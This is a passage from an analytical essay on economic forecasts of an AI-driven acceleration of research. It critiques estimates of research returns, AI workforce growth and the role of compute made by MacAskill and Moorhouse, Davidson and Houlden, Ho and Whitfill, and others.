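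The supplement to the 2026 version of *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research* shows how sensitive the estimate is to this assumption. With data extended to 2021, the estimated fall in ability is 52.6 percent. Based on the sensitivities Ekerdt and Wu report, it would be about 47 percent if a tenth of the increase in inequality had another cause. They also found that inequality rose within occupations and among researchers under 35, so a changing mix of jobs or an ageing workforce is unlikely to explain the increase.

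Evidence that does not involve pay provides better support. Ekerdt and Wu compared the aptitude-test scores of two generations of Americans, from surveys that began in 1979 and 1997. Scientists and engineers in the younger generation scored lower and varied more, while other workers' scores did not shift this way. They also cite a study of Denmark, which found that the average IQ of new doctoral students dropped substantially when the country expanded its PhD programmes after 2002. Both results support the direction of the estimate, but neither confirms that ability halved.

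Patent data are harder to interpret. Inventors who received their first patent in the 2010s earned about 42 percent fewer citations than those who started in the 1980s, after adjusting for grant year, field and number of co-authors. Ekerdt and Wu acknowledge that differences in experience could explain part of the gap. Newer inventors may also need longer to master a growing body of knowledge.

### Selection, duplication and copies of an AI system

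Ekerdt and Wu set λ to 1 and do not estimate how much work researchers duplicate, so their correction changes β. Selection and duplication both make additional researchers less productive. Average ability falls as research takes a larger share of the workforce, and stops falling when that share levels off. But duplication depends on the number of researchers, so it can keep getting worse as the population grows.

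A forecaster who fits the idea production function to headcounts can easily mistake selection for duplication. With β at 0.93, Ekerdt and Wu's figures are fitted equally well by raw headcounts with λ = 0.54 and by ability-adjusted input with λ = 1. A tenfold increase in researchers speeds up progress 3.5-fold if λ = 0.54 on raw headcounts, whereas a tenfold increase in researchers of constant ability speeds it up tenfold if λ = 1 on ability-adjusted input.

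The distinction matters for AI because copies of one system are all equally able, so a laboratory can run a million copies without resorting to less able researchers. This suggests that λ is closer to 1 for AI labour than for a human headcount, although that is an inference from how selection works and nobody has measured it. The adjustment applies only to a λ estimated from headcounts. A forecaster who has already corrected past input for ability would remove the same effect twice by also adjusting λ.

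However, copies of an AI system may duplicate one another's work more than people do. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) points out that such copies share the same biases. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

A toy example shows how this lowers λ. A field has 100 promising ideas, and each researcher picks one at random. On average, 100 researchers try 63 different ideas and 200 try 87, so doubling the workforce raises useful output by 37 percent, which corresponds to λ = 0.45. If the researchers are replaced with copies that all choose at random from the same 50 ideas, 100 copies try 43 ideas on average and 200 try 49. Doubling the workforce then raises output by only 13 percent, and λ falls to 0.18, even though the copies are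 all equally able.

Coordination could change this result. If the copies divided the list of 100 ideas among themselves, the first 100 copies would not duplicate any work. Trammell expects AI researchers to be easier to coordinate than people, because they can share code, experiment logs and context without years of training. He also thinks developers could eventually make AI teams more varied than human teams, though at present they are much less varied.

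Even with perfect coordination, the second hundred copies in the example would have nothing to do. Trammell makes a similar argument about research in general. A constant λ above zero implies that enough researchers could make progress arbitrarily fast, but no number of today's engineers could double a factory's productivity in ten minutes. He therefore proposes that effective research input is limited by whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the technology for dividing up and recombining their work. If that technology improves as fast as the AI workforce grows, the usual conditions for an explosion still apply. If it improves more slowly than the workforce grows but faster than technology as a whole, an explosion still happens, but later. If it improves even more slowly, growth could rise without accelerating.

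So removing selection raises λ for AI systems, and their similarity to one another lowers it. Ekerdt and Wu's work gives a rough estimate of the first effect, but there is no comparable estimate of the second. Trammell suggests giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same research problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, for a fixed period to see when additional agents start repeating work.

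### Ability, equipment and accumulated knowledge

A researcher today may achieve more than one in 1960 because of greater ability, better equipment or 60 more years of discoveries to build on. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Handbook of Methods* similarly divides growth in the economy's output per hour. It attributes part to capital per hour and part to labour composition, each weighted by its share of costs, and the rest to productivity.

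In the idea production function, ability and equipment are both part of research input, R. Ability counts as labour quality and equipment as capital. Accumulated knowledge belongs in the technology term, A^(1−β). Two researchers working in the same year with the same equipment can both read everything published so far, so a lasting difference between them is labour quality. If they are equally able but one has a better microscope, the difference is capital. If they are equally able and equipped but work 60 years apart, the difference is technology.

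Training can count as both labour quality and technology. A doctorate makes someone more productive than contemporaries without one, and that difference counts as labour quality. A doctorate in 2020 also covers discoveries that nobody had made in 1960, and that part counts as technology. A wage-based index separates the two because it compares the pay of people working at the same time.

An example shows what happens when an analyst mixes them up. In a hypothetical field, headcount grows by 3 percent a year, average ability falls by 1 percent, equipment grows by 5 percent and technology improves by 1.5 percent. Labour accounts for 70 percent of research spending, and λ is 1.

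| How the analyst counts input | Growth in input per year | β | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour adjusted for ability, plus equipment | 2.9% | 1.9 | 0.52 |
| Same, but ignoring the fall in ability | 3.6% | 2.4 | 0.42 |
| Labour adjusted for ability, without equipment | 2.0% | 1.3 | 0.75 |
| First row, with researchers counted as 1.5% better each year because of equipment or knowledge | 4.0% | 2.6 | 0.38 |

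The last row counts something twice. Equipment already has its own place in R, and knowledge is already in A. For knowledge, we can calculate the error exactly. If an analyst uses R′ = R × A^κ as the measure of input, where κ is the strength of the mistaken adjustment, the growth-rate equation becomes

g_A = θ R′^λ A^(−(β + λκ))

The estimate of β is too high by λκ. In the table, κ is 0.7 because labour has a weight of 0.7 and the analyst lets researcher quality rise in step with technology. If the forecaster combines this inflated β with a count of AI researchers that is not adjusted for quality, the forecast is too pessimistic.

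The opposite mistake makes an explosion look easier. Human researchers keep up with new discoveries, and a correctly estimated β already includes the benefit of doing so. A forecaster who uses that β but also counts a newer AI system as additional researchers because it has learned the latest methods counts this benefit twice. Research input then becomes proportional to A^(1+κ) instead of A, and progress appears to accelerate whenever r exceeds 1/(1+κ). With κ = 0.5, the threshold falls from 1 to 0.67.

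## Counting AI systems as researchers: the claim of 25-fold yearly growth

A developer can copy a trained AI system onto any suitable chip, so an AI workforce can grow much faster than a human one. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of Forethought, a research organisation, estimate that current trends could support 25-fold yearly growth in the number of AI researchers. The number of human researchers grows by about 4 percent a year, so MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that AI research effort is growing at least 600 times faster. They argue from this that AI would probably bring a century of technological progress within a decade.

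They measure AI research effort in researcher-equivalents, the number of additional remote human researchers it would take to make the same contribution if frontier AI did not exist. AI reaches parity when it adds as much to research as doubling the number of human researchers would.

### Where the 25 comes from

The number of copies that can run at once is the available inference compute divided by the compute one copy needs. If the available compute grows 2.5-fold each year and the compute each copy needs falls to a tenth, the number of copies grows 25-fold a year.

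The efficiency figure is based on prices. In late 2022, OpenAI charged $20 to process a million tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) with GPT-3.5. By early 2025, a million tokens cost about $0.04 with Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta that scored higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge (73 against 65 percent). MacAskill and Moorhouse describe this 500-fold drop in less than three years as roughly tenfold a year. The rate would be eightfold a year over three full years, and it is 15-fold a year over the 27 months between GPT-3.5's release and their publication.

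They also offer a theoretical argument. The computing power used in the largest training runs grows about 4.5-fold a year, and better algorithms make it go about three times as far, so "effective" training compute grows more than tenfold. Each doubling of effective training compute, they say, roughly halves the computing power needed to run a model of given ability. But the footnote supporting this gives a less favourable rate for language models. Developers get the best results by scaling a model's size and its training data together, so a model with half the parameters also needs half the data. It therefore takes a quarter of the computing power to train, but half as much to run. At that rate, a tenfold increase in effective training compute reduces the computing power needed to run a model by a factor of only 3.2. The one-for-one rate is closer to the result of an experiment with a simple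 board game, in which ten times more computing power in training reduced the amount needed during play by a factor of 15.

MacAskill and Moorhouse put the growth of inference compute at 2.5-fold a year, which lies between two estimates. The first is based on the total computing power of Nvidia's AI chips, which has grown about 2.3-fold a year since 2019, and assumes that the split between training and inference stays the same. The second, which they use as a check, multiplies the growth in AI companies' revenue, about twofold a year, by the yearly improvement in computing power per dollar, about 1.35-fold, to get 2.7-fold.

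All of this concerns AI systems in general. To get from growth in the number of AI systems to growth in research effort, they assume that research uses a constant share of inference compute. In the web version of the paper, they explain that this share need not be large. But the share can change. OpenAI, for example, increased the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference 100-fold. While such a share is rising, AI research effort can grow much faster than the number of AI systems.

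MacAskill and Moorhouse consider 25-fold an underestimate. Anthropic informally estimates that improvements made after the main training run, such as better prompting and tool use, contribute another threefold gain a year, which would raise the total to 75-fold. However, many of these methods have the model use more inference compute on each problem, and that compute can't also run additional copies.

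### Falling prices and rising efficiency

The price of a task done by a model depends on how much computation the task takes, what that computation costs and how much profit the seller adds. Only the amount of computation determines how many copies a given set of chips can run. A forecaster who uses the full fall in prices to measure efficiency gains treats cheaper chips and thinner profit margins as better software. Cheaper chips also help explain why the stock of computing power grows 2.5-fold a year, so the forecaster counts them twice.

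To separate these causes, *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) combined test results for language models with archived prices from April 2024 to November 2025. It measured the cost of running an entire test, because newer models often cost less per token but use more tokens. Among the models that offered the best performance for their price, the cost of reaching a given score fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 11.7-fold a year on competition mathematics.

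They then looked only at open-weight models. Any company can download and host these models, so competition keeps margins low. The decline was 4.6-fold a year for science and 4.7-fold for mathematics. When they also removed the improvement in hardware prices, the declines were 3.2-fold and 3.3-fold. These estimates are imprecise, with a 90 percent confidence interval for science of 1.5 to 6.8.

With efficiency growing 3.2-fold a year and inference compute 2.5-fold, the number of AI researchers grows eightfold a year, or between fourfold and 17-fold across the confidence interval. The eightfold figure matches the less favourable rate in MacAskill and Moorhouse's footnote.

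Part of the drop in running costs also depends on using more compute in training. Developers can train a small model on the answers of a larger one, or train it on far more data than is usual for its size. Tadepalli cites an estimate that such methods cut inference compute about tenfold but require 10 to 100 times as much training compute. A laboratory whose training compute has stopped growing cannot keep repeating these reductions.

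Some evidence supports a higher figure. Gundlach and colleagues found that prices fell 31-fold a year for models in the highest band of science scores, compared with 1.7-fold in the lowest, and a system able to do research would presumably be near the top. But the 31-fold decline still includes changes in hardware costs and profit margins. The cost of running the best model at the time also rose between threefold and 18-fold a year, as models grew larger and reasoned for longer. A laboratory that always switches to the best model therefore gains fewer copies than the efficiency figures suggest, although each copy is more capable. The 25-fold and eightfold estimates both describe a population whose ability stays constant.

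### Six hundred times faster

A 25-fold yearly increase in AI research effort is growth of 2,400 percent, which is 600 times the 4 percent yearly growth in human research effort. This ratio depends on the length of the period, because percentage growth compounds. Over a month, AI research effort grows by 30.8 percent and human research effort by 0.327 percent, a ratio of 94. Over a decade, the same trends give a ratio of about 200 trillion.

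Measuring growth in log points avoids the problem. The AI workforce grows by 3.22 log points a year and the human workforce by 0.039, so AI research effort doubles about 82 times as often as human research effort, whatever the period. The table compares the two ratios for several forecasts. The first, third and fifth rows are scenarios from MacAskill and Moorhouse. The first assumes that AI speeds up its own software research. The third assumes that it does not, and that training runs approach the limits of the power supply. The fifth describes the decade after parity if training runs can no longer grow at all.

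| Forecast | Growth in AI effort per year | Ratio to human growth, annual percentages | Ratio, log points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software feedback loop | 50-fold | 1,225 | 100 |
| Current trends | 25-fold | 600 | 82 |
| No feedback loop | 12-fold | 275 | 63 |
| Efficiency from Gundlach and colleagues | 8-fold | 175 | 53 |
| Conservative, after parity | 5-fold | 100 | 41 |

In annual percentages, growth in the conservative scenario is a sixth of the current rate, while in log points it is half.

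MacAskill and Moorhouse write that even if AI progress slowed by a factor of 100, total research labour would still grow far more rapidly than before. Whether this holds depends on how the slowdown is measured. If yearly growth falls from 2,400 percent to 24 percent, AI effort grows six times as fast as human effort. But if each doubling takes 100 times as long, AI effort grows by only 3.3 percent a year, less than human effort does now.

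### AI's share of total research effort

Neither ratio gives the growth of total research effort, which also depends on how much of it AI already supplies. If AI and human labour are perfect substitutes and AI starts with a share s of the total, then after a year total effort has multiplied by

25s + 1.04(1 − s)

The following table also shows the result under Cobb-Douglas, with each share held constant.

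| AI's initial share | Growth in total effort, perfect substitutes | Growth, Cobb-Douglas |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 6% | 4% |
| 1% | 28% | 7% |
| 10% | 3.4-fold | 43% |
| 50% (parity) | 13-fold | 5.1-fold |

AI research effort could grow 25-fold a year and go almost unnoticed for years. The world has roughly ten million researchers, and MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine starting with an AI workforce equivalent to 100,000 of them, about 1 percent. At 25-fold yearly growth, that workforce would have been equivalent to six people three years earlier. It would match the human workforce within 18 months of reaching 1 percent, or in a little over two years if it grew eightfold a year.

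These dates assume that enough copies of an AI system can replace any researcher. If AI systems cannot do some essential part of the work, running more of them does not bring parity, and the figures in the perfect-substitutes column are too high. MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge that others may disagree with their assumption that AI research effort rises in proportion to the number of AI researchers. They expect parity within two decades and think it could come much sooner.

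### Should human researchers get the same adjustment?

Critics object that the comparison treats AI and human researchers differently. The AI figure rises with computing power and software efficiency, but the human figure is not adjusted for the better computers and software that people also get every year.

One possible answer is that computing power limits AI researchers much more than human ones. The critics respond that if more computing power makes AI researchers more productive, by letting them reanalyse old data and run simulations, it should do the same for people. One of the paper's authors has replied to the criticism but has not addressed this point. The reply concedes that the trends may not last and that test scores may not carry over to real work.

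Whether the objection holds depends on what the computing power is used for. In the 25-fold calculation, inference compute and efficiency determine the number of AI researchers, much as population growth and universities determine the number of human ones, and the ability of each AI copy stays the same. The right comparison is therefore growth in the number of human researchers, adjusted to hold ability constant. Ekerdt and Wu put growth in the number of US researchers at 2.6 percent a year, or 1.4 percent after adjusting for declining ability. Measured against the lower figure, AI effort grows 230 times as fast in log points, instead of 82 times. This fairer comparison widens the gap, so the objection fails for this use of computing power.

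However, the 4 percent that MacAskill and Moorhouse use is their rounded version of Bloom and colleagues' growth in research spending divided by the wage, not a headcount. That spending includes equipment, which makes up about 30 percent of the US total in the data MacAskill and Moorhouse cite, and other non-labour costs. The AI figure includes no equipment except the chips that run the copies. To that extent the critics are right that the two sides are not alike, though here the human side has the additional input.

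Raising the human count to reflect people's use of AI tools would count some work twice. If a programmer gets twice as much done with an AI assistant, the extra work already counts as AI's under the definition of a researcher-equivalent, because the programmer could not have done it without frontier AI. Other tools, such as better microscopes, may help both the human and AI workforces. If they raise the output of each by the same factor, the ratio between the two workforces does not change.

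The remaining case is tools that help only people. Suppose they make human researchers 10 percent more productive each year. Human effort then grows by 14.4 percent a year instead of 4, and the ratio of AI growth to human growth falls from 600 to 167, or from 82 to 24 if growth is measured in log points. Total effort still grows 13-fold in the year after parity, because nearly all of the growth comes from AI. When AI supplies only 1 percent of research, including the productivity gain raises growth in total effort from 28 to 38 percent. The objection therefore weakens the claim of "600 times faster" much more than the forecast of growth after parity.

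### A century of progress in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse convert research effort into technological progress with the idea production function for the whole economy, g_A = θ R^λ A^(−β). They set λ to 0.75, the value Bloom and colleagues assumed, and β to 2.4, the estimate that follows from it. If effort grows by 4 percent a year, technology then grows by 1.25 percent a year. A century of progress in a decade means technology grows ten times as fast for ten years.

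Sustaining a tenfold faster pace of progress for a decade takes two increases in effort. First, effort must immediately jump 21.5-fold, or 10^(1/0.75), because the pace of progress rises as the 0.75 power of effort. Effort must then keep growing ten times as fast as usual, because ideas also get harder to find ten times as fast. MacAskill and Moorhouse treat ten times the usual 4 percent yearly growth as 40 percent, which compounds to 29-fold over the decade. Multiplying the two increases gives about 620, and they conclude that effort must rise by a factor of 600 or more.

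That figure is somewhat too low, again because annual growth rates compound and can't simply be multiplied by ten. A century of ordinary growth at 4 percent a year raises effort 50-fold, and fitting that growth into the accelerated decade takes 48 percent a year. The required increase then becomes about 1,090-fold. If effort grows smoothly instead of jumping at the start, solving the equation gives an increase of about 2,600-fold, or 120 percent a year.

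Their conservative scenario is well above all three figures. Each year after parity, inference compute doubles and efficiency improves 2.5-fold, so AI effort grows fivefold a year and about ten-million-fold in a decade. The assumed efficiency gain is lower than the 3.2-fold that Gundlach and colleagues measured, so the scenario does not depend on the tenfold figure. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that technology would improve about 50-fold, equivalent to more than 300 years of ordinary progress. The exact solution is 33-fold, or 280 years.

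The scenario still has room for error. If efficiency gains in training carry over to inference only at the less favourable rate in the paper's footnote, efficiency improves 100-fold over the decade instead of 10,000-fold, and AI effort rises 100,000-fold. The model then gives about 175 years of progress.

### Matching β to the measure of input

This calculation combines two different measures of research input. Bloom and colleagues estimated β using research spending divided by a wage, while the forecast counts copies of an AI system. A β estimated on one measure gives correct results with another only if the two grow at the same rate, both in the period used for the estimate and in the forecast. Whether the past rates match depends on whose count of researchers is used. In Bloom and colleagues' comparison for the United States, the number of researchers kept pace with wage-deflated spending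 after 1950, but Ekerdt and Wu's count grew by only 2.6 percent a year, against the 4 percent that MacAskill and Moorhouse use for spending. Future rates will not match once AI labour can grow without a matching increase in equipment.

The two increases in effort from the previous calculation show how much this matters. In steady growth, the effort needed for a century in a decade is

10^(1/λ) × (the rise in effort over an ordinary century)

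β no longer appears, because it is already reflected in how much effort a century of progress used to take. A forecaster can therefore switch to another measure of input by replacing the second factor. The table does this with λ fixed at 0.75, using Ekerdt and Wu's figures for the number of researchers. It assumes that technology grew steadily over the period and that each growth rate would have continued for a century.

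| Measure of input | Past growth per year | Rise needed for a century in a decade |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers, adjusted for ability | 1.4% | 90-fold |
| Researchers, unadjusted | 2.6% | 280-fold |
| Research spending divided by the wage | 4% | 1,090-fold |
| Same, but only cognitive labour grows | 4% | 21,800-fold in cognitive labour |

AI copies of constant ability belong in the first row. MacAskill and Moorhouse pair them with a β from the third row, which makes the century look about 12 times harder to achieve than it would be on a consistent count. They mention Ekerdt and Wu's finding, but treat it as a reason to use a λ closer to 1 instead of a lower β.

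But the first row assumes that equipment for AI copies will improve as it did for past researchers, who got more and better equipment as their numbers grew. A headcount leaves this equipment out of research input, so the estimated relationship between people and progress includes its benefits. If equipment for AI copies does not improve in the same way, the last row is the better guide. Bloom and colleagues' measure covers the whole research budget, so an increase in labour alone should count only in proportion to labour's share of that budget.

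In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse set out a version of this, combining cognitive labour with physical inputs in a Cobb-Douglas function and giving labour a weight of 0.7, based on its share of US research spending. With physical inputs fixed, the initial jump in cognitive labour has to be 3.7 times larger, and its growth afterwards 43 percent faster. In the main text they allow for this by raising the requirement from 1,000-fold to 10,000-fold. Compounding the percentages correctly gives 21,800-fold, and the requirement is higher still if labour and equipment are harder to substitute for each other than Cobb-Douglas assumes.

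So the choice of measure changes the requirement by a factor of about 240. Even the highest figure in the table is less than the 100,000-fold rise in the most cautious version of the conservative scenario, and far below 10^7.

### When extra researchers have little left to do

The forecast is more vulnerable to its assumption about parallel work. With λ constant at 0.75, an immediate ten-million-fold rise in effort would speed up progress 178,000-fold. Bloom and colleagues studied a 23-fold rise in effort over eight decades in the US economy, and even within that range they could not estimate λ separately from β.

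A footnote in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* credits Trammell with an alternative. A growing AI workforce would probably begin with the tasks that are easiest to divide up. As it got larger, the remaining work would increasingly consist of experiments that have to happen one after another, and additional researchers would mostly wait for results. To represent this, the footnote replaces the power function with a logarithm:

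g_A = θ ln R

The percentage gain from one percent more effort is then 1/ln R. To match λ = 0.75 today, R must be measured in units that make ln R equal to 4/3. A ten-million-fold increase adds 16.1 to ln R, bringing it to 17.5, so progress becomes 13 times as fast. The equation omits the rising difficulty of finding ideas, so this is the result even if ideas stop getting harder to find. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that the case for a century in a decade "no longer seems clear", especially once the equation includes that difficulty.

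It is weaker than the 13-fold figure suggests, because progress reaches that pace only at the end of the decade. If effort grows fivefold a year, progress averages seven times its ordinary pace, which gives 70 years of progress over the decade. Multiplying the right-hand side by A^(−2.4) to restore the rising difficulty of research reduces this to 38 years. The next table compares the two functions for three rates of growth in research effort, with β = 2.4 and ordinary technological growth of 1.25 percent in both.

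| Growth in effort per year | Years of ordinary progress in a decade, power function | Logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| 5-fold | 280 | 38 |
| 8-fold | 390 | 43 |
| 25-fold | 660 | 53 |

All three growth rates produce far more than a century of progress with the power function, but none produces much more than half a century with the logarithm. With the logarithm, 25-fold growth produces only 15 more years of progress than fivefold growth. The two functions give the same result for a small increase in effort today, so we could not choose between them by measuring the effect of a few more researchers.

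## Headcount as the input to AI software progress

MacAskill and Moorhouse take their β from the economy as a whole. Eth and Davidson try to estimate the return to research, r, for AI software specifically, by comparing growth in the software's efficiency with growth in the number of human researchers. If efficiency doubles more often than the workforce does, r is above 1. They assume the same return will apply once AI systems do the research, which lets them use the past record of human researchers as evidence about a software intelligence explosion.

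### Efficiency growth against the number of authors

Most of their values come from Erdil and colleagues, who studied several kinds of software. For four of these, Erdil and colleagues measure research input as the number of people who published papers on the subject, according to OpenAlex, a database of academic publications. The table gives growth in log points per year. The growth in authors follows from the ratios of growth rates that Erdil and colleagues report, and r is their median estimate.

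| Software | Period | Efficiency growth | Growth in authors | r (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | 0.92 | 0.64 | 1.4 (0.8–2.4) |
| Reinforcement learning | 2015–2019 | 0.76 | 0.46 | 1.6 (0.5–3.7) |
| SAT solvers | 1997–2018 | 0.35 | 0.08 | 3.5 (1.3–6.9) |
| Linear programming | 1998–2018 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 1.1 (0.2–3.1) |

Reinforcement learning systems learn by trial and error, and efficiency here means how little experience they need. SAT solvers check whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once. Linear programming finds the best solution to a problem with linear constraints.

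Each estimate rests on a single figure for progress over the whole period. Erdil and colleagues started from a wide range of values for r, with 90 percent of the probability between 0.03 and 37.5, and used that figure to narrow it. With so little data, they could not test whether the idea production function fits or whether another measure of input would fit better. Some of the figures are also rough. The one for SAT solvers combines Moore's law with a remark in a paper's abstract that better algorithms had mattered at least as much as better hardware.

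The data for the chess engine Stockfish include 255 measurements of efficiency between 2013 and 2024. Efficiency grew by 55 percent a year and research input by 23 percent, a ratio of 2.4, but fitting the full equation gave a return (r) of only 0.83. At that return, the growth in input could sustain efficiency growth of only about 19 percent a year. Stockfish's faster growth was therefore temporary, and dividing the growth rates overstates the return. Nobody can check the other four estimates for the same problem, because they lack a year-by-year record.

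The input for Stockfish is the number of tests that its developers' shared platform completes each day. Tests use computers, so the estimate of 0.83 is closer to a return on experimental compute than to a return on researchers, although Eth and Davidson list it alongside the others. Erdil and colleagues found a statistically significant effect of input on progress for chess (p = 0.004), but not for the US economy when they used Bloom and colleagues' data (p = 0.13). They warn that even for chess, the effect may partly run the other way, since people put more work into a project when it looks promising.

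Eth and Davidson add a rough estimate for algorithms of all kinds. The median algorithm improved by 28 percent a year on large problems, while US programming jobs and computer science degrees grew by about 7 percent a year, which gives an r of 4. Most of these programmers presumably never worked on those algorithms, and Eth and Davidson put little trust in the result.

They consider computer vision the most relevant of these cases and raise its estimate of 1.4 for two reasons. The estimate leaves out both improvements made after the main training run, such as fine-tuning and better prompting, and new capabilities that do not show up as efficiency gains. Accounting for each might double r, so they settle on a range of about 1 to 4. They then use their judgement to halve this range to between 0.5 and 2, because hardware grew throughout the period of the data but stays fixed in a software intelligence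 explosion. They expect a lower value if progress needs large experiments and a higher one if methods that need little compute, such as prompting, can produce large gains.

### Adjusting the return for fixed hardware

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) replaces this range with a series of explicit adjustments.

| Reason for the adjustment | Change | r |
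|---|---|---|
| Computer vision, with authors as the input | – | 1.4 |
| More efficient training produces more capable systems | × 2 | 2.8 |
| Improvements after the main training run | × 1.45 | 4 |
| Experimental compute stops growing | × 0.75 | 3 |
| Researchers get no larger computers to design new algorithms for | × 9/16 | 1.7 |
| Returns worsen before AI research is fully automated | − 0.5 | 1.2 |

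The final value is close to 1, and the adjustments are large and uncertain. For example, the factor of 2 for capability lies between 1.7, from small machine-learning experiments, and 2.5, from studies of human productivity. Using 1.7 gives a final value of 1.0, and using 2.5 gives 1.5. The factor of 9/16 is the ratio of two estimates of how long efficiency in image recognition takes to double, nine months and 16 months. OpenAI's 16-month estimate measures efficiency at a fixed level of performance, but it also covers a shorter period.

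The 25 percent reduction for experimental compute looks too small under the model that Davidson and Houlden use. In that model, research effort is a Cobb-Douglas combination of cognitive labour and experimental compute, each with an elasticity of 0.5. If compute had grown only as fast as the number of researchers, half of the past growth in effort would have come from compute. Removing that half would cut r by 50 percent, and the remaining adjustments would then bring r down to 0.8.

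A 25 percent cut is consistent with the model only if useful experimental compute grew a third as fast as the number of researchers. Davidson and Houlden think it might have grown slowly because the most informative experiments are almost as large as the biggest training runs, which have grown along with the supply of chips, so laboratories cannot run many more such experiments than before.

To allow for uncertainty, they let r vary from 0.4 to 3.6, which gives about a 60 percent chance that progress accelerates after full automation. If the median were 0.8 and the range proportionally as wide, the chance would be about 40 percent.

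#### The initial speed-up

Software progress can jump when AI takes over research, even if progress later slows. Davidson and Houlden imagine an AI company that replaces each researcher with 30 equally able AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. This would raise cognitive labour 900-fold, and they estimate that software progress would become 2 to 32 times as fast, with a median of 8.

Several rough methods inform this range. Five AI researchers, asked directly, gave answers for overall AI progress that averaged fivefold, which corresponds to tenfold for software if software accounts for half of progress. When they estimated each source of improvement separately, the corresponding figure was 28-fold. A calculation based on other interviews gave 21-fold. The model itself, with λ = 0.6, gives

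30^(0.6 × 0.5) × 30^0.5 = 2.8 × 5.5 = 15

The first factor accounts for the number of copies and the second for their speed. Only the first includes λ, because a researcher who thinks faster does not duplicate anyone's work. If a forecaster treated the whole increase as 900 times as many researchers, the same model would give 900^0.3, or 7.7. If the forecaster also left out compute, it would give 900^0.6, or 59. Davidson and Houlden chose a median below most of their estimates because weaker AI systems will probably have already made some of the easier improvements.

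In their simulations, the speed-up and the later feedback together have about a 60 percent chance of producing more than three years of AI progress in one year, and a 20 percent chance of producing more than ten.

### Staff and computing power grew together

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill (2025) repeated the author-based calculation for three areas of AI. Their central estimates of r range from 1.2 to 1.9, according to Chan and colleagues. The estimate for language models is the highest and the only one whose 90 percent interval, 1.07 to 3.2, is entirely above 1.

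Ho and Whitfill doubt these results themselves. AI companies bought far more computing power for experiments while they were hiring more researchers, so an estimate based on headcount gives people credit for both. Ho and Whitfill therefore made a second calculation with figures for OpenAI from late 2022 to 2025. Staff grew by 0.85 log points a year and compute by 1.3, while the efficiency of AI software in general grew by 1.1, or threefold. From OpenAI's research budget, they put the elasticity of research effort with respect to compute at about two-thirds. The returns are then

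- on staff alone: 1.1 / 0.85 = 1.3
- on staff and compute: 1.1 / (⅔ × 1.3 + ⅓ × 0.85) = 1.1 / 1.15 = 0.96
- when only labour can grow: 0.96 × ⅓ = 0.32

The last figure is the relevant one for a software intelligence explosion if experimental compute stays fixed and the inputs combine as in a Cobb-Douglas function. It is a quarter of the figure based on staff.

Ho and Whitfill consider values of the elasticity from 0.59, based on OpenAI's 2024 spending on salaries and research compute, to 0.75, where pay covers only research staff but includes their shares in the company. Over this range, the return on both inputs stays between 0.93 and 0.99, while the return on labour alone falls from 0.40 to 0.23.

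The compute figure is also uncertain because it comes from OpenAI's spending. If it doesn't already account for falling prices, the quantity of compute grew faster than the figure implies. Including the 1.35-fold yearly improvement in computing power per dollar that MacAskill and Moorhouse use would raise compute growth to 1.6 log points and lower the return on both inputs to 0.81.

Ho and Whitfill also divide their author-based estimates by three, which lowers the central values to between 0.4 and 0.6. Dividing by three is correct if the number of authors tracks research input as a whole. If it tracks only labour, and compute grew about 1.5 times as fast as labour, as it did at OpenAI, they should divide by four.

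Staff and compute rose together, so historical data alone cannot show how much each contributed to progress. A similar problem prevents separate estimates of λ and β for the US economy, where Erdil and colleagues calculate that 66 years of data amount to only about three independent observations. Ho and Whitfill avoid this problem by using budget shares.

#### How much does fixed compute matter?

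Interviews with AI researchers suggest that compute matters less than the budget implies. Davidson and Houlden cite a survey in which researchers expected a tenfold cut in computing power to slow their progress by 40 percent. With λ = 0.6, a compute elasticity of two-thirds implies a 60 percent slowdown. The researchers' answer corresponds to an elasticity of about 0.37, which would raise the return on labour alone from 0.32 to 0.68.

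A more fundamental objection is that better software also reduces the computation that experiments need. Eth and Davidson point out that if a training run needs half as much computation, the same chips can do twice as many such runs. Experimental compute would then grow in step with software even if the stock of chips stayed fixed. Both inputs would grow, and the relevant return would be 0.96 instead of 0.32. Researchers can also learn about large systems from small experiments, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power.

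Small experiments may be less informative about the discoveries that matter most. Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* reports that the algorithmic improvements with the largest benefits at scale also need the most compute to find and test. If experiments have to grow with the largest models, reducing the compute needed for training does not make more experiments possible. How far the return then falls also depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute. A Cobb-Douglas function, which sets σ to 1, assumes that additional researchers can always make up for some of the missing compute.

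Leaving compute out has a large effect on forecasts. Chan and colleagues leave it out for simplicity and calculate from Ho and Whitfill's estimates that progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half of full automation. They use averages of 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, so each doubling of software takes 76 percent as long as the one before. If compute is included and labour's elasticity is one-third, λ is in effect 0.47, and each doubling takes 46 percent longer than the last.

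Even without this correction, the figure of a year and a half depends on a λ above 1. Ho and Whitfill call such values unrealistic, but hope that r is more reliable than λ or β alone. But the speed of the acceleration depends on the difference between λ and β. With the same r but λ = 0.6, the tenfold acceleration would take about three years.

### How fast does AI software improve?

The threefold yearly improvement in these calculations is at the low end of current estimates. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, collected several estimates of the yearly reduction in the training compute needed to reach a given performance. Two of them were threefold, one was sixfold and another was 16-fold, all with very wide margins of error. Epoch AI's own best guess, which includes improvements after the main training run, is tenfold a year, with an 80 percent interval from twofold to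 50-fold.

Replacing a threefold improvement with a tenfold one about doubles estimates of r, whereas Epoch AI says it should raise them several-fold. The increase is smaller because r compares growth in log points, and a tenfold improvement is 2.30 log points against 1.10 for threefold. The table applies a range of growth rates to Ho and Whitfill's figures for OpenAI.

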